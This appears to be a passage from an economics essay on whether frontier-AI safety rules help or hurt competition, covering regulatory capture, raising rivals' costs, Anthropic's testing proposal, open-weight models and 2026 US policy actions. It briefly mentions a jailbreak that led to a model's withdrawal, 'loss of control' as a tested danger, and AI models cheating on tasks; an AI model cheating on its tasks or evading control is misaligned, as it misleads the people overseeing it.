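A company can try to spread its safety practices by example, as Amodei says Anthropic does, or it can ask the government to require them. In June 2026, Amodei called for laws that would make frontier developers submit their models to outside testing and let the government block models that failed. Critics replied that such laws would protect Anthropic from competitors. If the critics are right, developers' conduct on safety helps determine how many developers there are, which reverses Mason and Bain's causal order.

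### Regulation as a favour to industry

The best-known economic argument behind this suspicion comes from Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*. He wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and operates mainly for its benefit. Economists call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase never appears in Stigler's article.

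Stigler argued that an industry with political influence usually prefers protection from new competitors to money. By his figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive, but existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Regulators could be very effective at keeping newcomers out; when he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

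Private interests can also influence a rule that has a real public purpose. By the early 1930s, every American state limited the weight of trucks, which damage roads. Stigler found that the limits were looser in states with better roads, as expected if the aim was to protect roads. But they were also looser where many farmers owned trucks, and where railways mostly carried goods over long distances, where trucks competed poorly. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

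A ProMarket essay written 50 years after Stigler's article lists the article's sweeping claim about regulation first among its weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder claim that even rules that improve health or safety can weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford the tests American law requires far more easily than small ones can, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms led many smaller banks to leave the market. Peltzman's claim is easier to apply to AI because it doesn't assume that anyone acted in bad faith.

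### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals more. In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) argued that this strategy has advantages over selling at a loss to drive a rival out. A rival whose costs rise sells less right away, so the dominant firm gains even if the rival stays in business. They noted that a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while being "virtually costless" to the dominant firm.

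In a model with one dominant firm and many small ones, suppose that each $1 rise in price leads buyers to purchase 1 million fewer units and the small firms to supply 3 million more. A new standard then adds $4 to the small firms' cost per unit. If the dominant firm keeps its output the same, the price rises by 3/(3 + 1) of that amount, or $3. The dominant firm profits if the standard adds less than $3 to its own cost per unit. Where new firms can't enter, even a standard that costs every firm the same can sometimes raise the whole industry's profits, because the price may rise by more than average cost does.

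Much of the cost of testing an AI model is fixed, because testing takes about as much work for a model with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that most of the theory concerns costs that rise with output. A fixed cost weighs most heavily on small firms. If compliance costs $50 million a year, a firm with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.5 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a firm with $100 million spends 50 percent.

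A safety rule can affect the number of firms just as unevenly. In the earlier Cournot example, a $16 billion market with a fixed cost of $1 billion per firm supports four leading developers. A rule that adds $50 million to each firm's fixed cost lowers the number only to 3.9. Suppose that followers, which copy the leaders cheaply, serve a separate $1 billion market and have a fixed cost of $10 million each. That market supports ten firms without the rule but only about four with it.

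### Anthropic's proposal and its critics

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies design them badly. He wants a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's. If a model's training compute exceeded a threshold, qualified outsiders would test it for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft.

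Amodei had favoured lighter rules until then, partly because early laws might have required the wrong precautions. He warns, based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, that low-value requirements can end up taking 95 percent of the compliance effort. A law with such requirements would burden small developers without making anyone much safer.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that people would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance. Eric Miller, a technology and regulatory adviser, made that accusation in July in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026). He argues that only rich companies could afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up could not manage the paperwork. He compares Anthropic's proposal to letting the makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics.

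The ten-person start-up is a poor example because the proposal would almost certainly exempt it. Anthropic's detailed version, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A $50 million compliance cost would therefore be at most 10 percent of revenue for a developer that met the revenue test, and at most 5 percent of research spending for one that met the spending test. An exemption for small firms fits Stigler's finding that they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the original oil quotas, for example, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8 percent.

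Thresholds still do not exempt every newcomer. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state governments, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up meeting the revenue threshold in the state rules the company supports. WIRED replied that a handful of promising, well-funded start-ups arguably could. These are the newcomers most likely to challenge the leaders. A firm just below the threshold would have a reason to stay there, or to sell itself to a larger company that already complies.

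Independent evaluators may also be scarce. Anthropic's framework acknowledges that a mature market for them doesn't yet exist. A newcomer could lose months waiting for an evaluator. The framework suggests paying evaluators from a common fund and sometimes assigning them to developers at random. These measures are mainly meant to keep evaluators honest, but the fund could also make testing cheaper for small developers if large ones contributed more.

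The motive behind a proposed rule and the cost of complying with it are both hard to judge before the details exist. OpenAI published a proposal for federal rules eight days before Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that OpenAI's proposal describes how federal law would override state laws much more fully than it describes the tests, thresholds or assessors. Those details would determine who pays for compliance.

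According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. This pattern could reflect the leading companies' interests, since such rules cost them almost nothing, as in Salop and Scheffman's example. But legislators who wanted only to protect the public might also start with practices that companies have shown to be workable.

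### Open-weight models

Size thresholds give less protection to large developers that publish their weights. Anthropic's framework doesn't ban publishing weights, but it would let an agency act if a model, "as deployed", posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its safeguards. A company that keeps its weights private can refuse dangerous requests and block abusive users, but anyone who downloads a model can remove such safeguards. The agency could therefore pass a closed model and fail an equally capable open one.

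In extreme cases, the agency could also require a developer to restrict access to a model it had already released. An open-weight developer can't do this, because it can't recall the copies people have downloaded. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill drafted in July, defines deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights would count as deployment.

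This is a stronger objection to the proposal than the cost of paperwork. Open-weight models limit what the leaders can charge, so a rule that kept the best of them off the market would raise the leaders' profits. It might also push customers towards Chinese models, since an American agency has little power over a company in Beijing. But there is a real safety reason to treat open models differently, and a developer could support the rule either to prevent biological attacks or to get rid of free competitors.

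Changing the threshold from compute to capability creates a similar conflict. As methods improve, a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations may eventually be dangerous, and Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense over time. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act already uses one, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, though it requires developers only to give the government access, not to get its approval before release. A capability threshold would cover small developers that cheaply match the frontier, the firms that size thresholds are meant to spare.

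### When scrutiny of the leaders helps newcomers

Safety demands can also make entry easier if they fall mainly on established companies. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) models an established company and a newcomer that each choose how much of their training data to label for performance and how much for safety. The established company must meet a stricter safety standard because regulators and the public watch it more closely. The two goals partly conflict, so meeting that standard makes its model less useful. The newcomer enters the market once its model performs better than the established company's.

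With no safety standard for the newcomer, it can enter with a finite amount of data even if the established company has an infinite amount. Let L be the safety violation of a model trained only for performance, and τ the violation that the established company can get away with. The data the newcomer needs is then proportional to

(√L − √τ)^(−2/ν),

where ν measures how fast performance improves with data. The paper uses 0.34, an estimate for language models. If L is 1, tightening the established company's limit from 0.49 to 0.25 reduces the data the newcomer needs by about 95 percent.

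The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly if it faces similar standards. If its own standard stays fixed and the gap between the performance the two companies could reach with unlimited data halves, the newcomer needs about 8 times as much data, or at least 15 times as much if the gap was already small. Exempting small developers therefore saves them money and also lets them compete by being less safe, which Jagadeesan and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

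The model is much simpler than a real market. Its companies fit straight-line relationships to data, every customer picks the best-performing product, and it doesn't show whether the newcomer survives. It also assumes that safety and performance conflict. They did when Moonshot removed cyberattack material, which lowered its AI model's hacking score, but an AI model that cheats less on its tasks is both safer and more useful.

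### What Washington did in 2026

In 2026, the US government began to influence who could sell which models, mostly without new laws. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left "covered frontier model" for agencies to define later. The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

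Goldstein and Salib estimate that the leaders are six months ahead of their followers, so a developer that waits a month gives up a sixth of its lead over followers that don't wait. The order could also affect competition among customers. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the government helps choose the "trusted partners" that get early access. The aim is to protect critical infrastructure, but a bank on the list could start using a better model weeks before its competitors.

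On June 12, two days after Amodei's essay appeared, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners' use of Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. The government cited a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the jailbreak was and said that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Lawfare reported that the models returned on July 1.

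Rivals could win Anthropic's customers during those 19 days even if their own models were no safer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed a jailbreak report from Amazon and did not rest on any formal testing. Amazon sells its own models but also owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with computing, so Amazon's commercial interest is unclear. If one company's safety complaint can take another's product off the market, companies will be tempted to complain about competitors. Transformer adds that the administration already disliked Anthropic, which makes the administration's motive hard to judge.

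The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog argues that export rules fit the case poorly, partly because the Commerce Department had rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on its control list. Amodei's essay had asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The withdrawal shows why such protection matters for competition, since companies can't prepare for decisions based on an official's dislike the way they can for a published test.

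OpenAI was next, confirming on June 26 that, under government pressure, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group of government-vetted organizations. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such limits could help Chinese rivals sell competing models. In August the administration reportedly completed its framework for early access but kept it secret, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Secret rules favour developers that already deal with the officials who apply them. But the two companies that lost sales in June were among the largest developers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had captured the regulator.

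The White House then turned to written promises. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the administration's Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. The accord includes internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

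On December 3, the companies and the president's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and the deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

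While the accord remains voluntary, it burdens only six large companies, which should slightly help newcomers. That advantage could disappear if the White House gives the accord legal force, which it is considering, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The six companies would already comply with standards they helped set, while newcomers would have to start from scratch.

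### Rules that relieve everyone

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals in a race spend less on safety than they would like. Bueno de Mesquita argues in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support common rules because these "reduce pressure to sacrifice safety". This possible reason for seeking regulation has little to do with keeping competitors out.

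Suppose extra testing costs a developer $50 million a year. If it tests alone, it also loses $200 million in sales to faster rivals. If a law requires every developer to test, the developer loses no sales, and the lower risk of an accident is worth $100 million to it. It would therefore lobby for the law but would not test without it. This is what one would expect from a company in a race to the bottom, though critics could call it hypocrisy.

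*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) examines a company that creates a general model and a specialist that adapts it. It finds that well-chosen safety standards for both work as a commitment, making the model safer and better performing than it would be with no regulation or with rules for only one of them.

The two motives would lead a company to favor regulating different firms. A company that wants relief from the race needs rules for its closest rivals and gains little from burdening firms too small to threaten it. One that wants protection from newcomers prefers rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Anthropic's thresholds fit the first motive better. Its approach to open weights fits both, because free models that trail by a few months limit the leaders' prices and push them to release quickly. A company could easily have both motives.

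### Cause and effect in both directions

Safety rules can raise or lower concentration, and concentration may in turn affect how carefully developers test. This makes Demsetz's objection to Bain harder to answer, because both effects can operate at once. Let c be the concentration of a market and s the amount of testing, each measured as a difference from the average:

s = βc + u and c = γs + v.

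Here β is the effect of concentration on testing, γ is the effect of testing on concentration, and u and v stand for all other influences. If u and v are unrelated and vary by the same amount, a regression of testing on concentration gives a slope of

(β + γ)/(1 + γ²).

| Effect of concentration on testing (β) | Effect of testing on concentration (γ) | Slope the researcher finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
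| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The first two cases look identical to the researcher, but breaking up large developers would reduce testing in the first and have no direct effect on it in the second. In the third case, concentration makes developers less careful, yet the researcher finds more testing in more concentrated markets because testing drives out small firms.

The order of events may not show what caused what. If large developers adopt a practice and lawmakers require it two years later, small firms may leave the market long after the practice began. Developers may also start testing more before a law takes effect because they expect it to pass.

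The November chip rule might provide a better test, because it could slow Chinese developers for reasons unrelated to safety. If the American developers that compete most directly with Chinese models then tested for longer than other American developers, that would suggest competition had been shortening their tests. But the accord's deadlines fall within weeks of the rule, so a researcher would need to compare companies that had all signed the accord. To measure how safety rules affect competition, a researcher could compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold such as Anthropic's $500 million, once such a law exists and enough companies are near the threshold.
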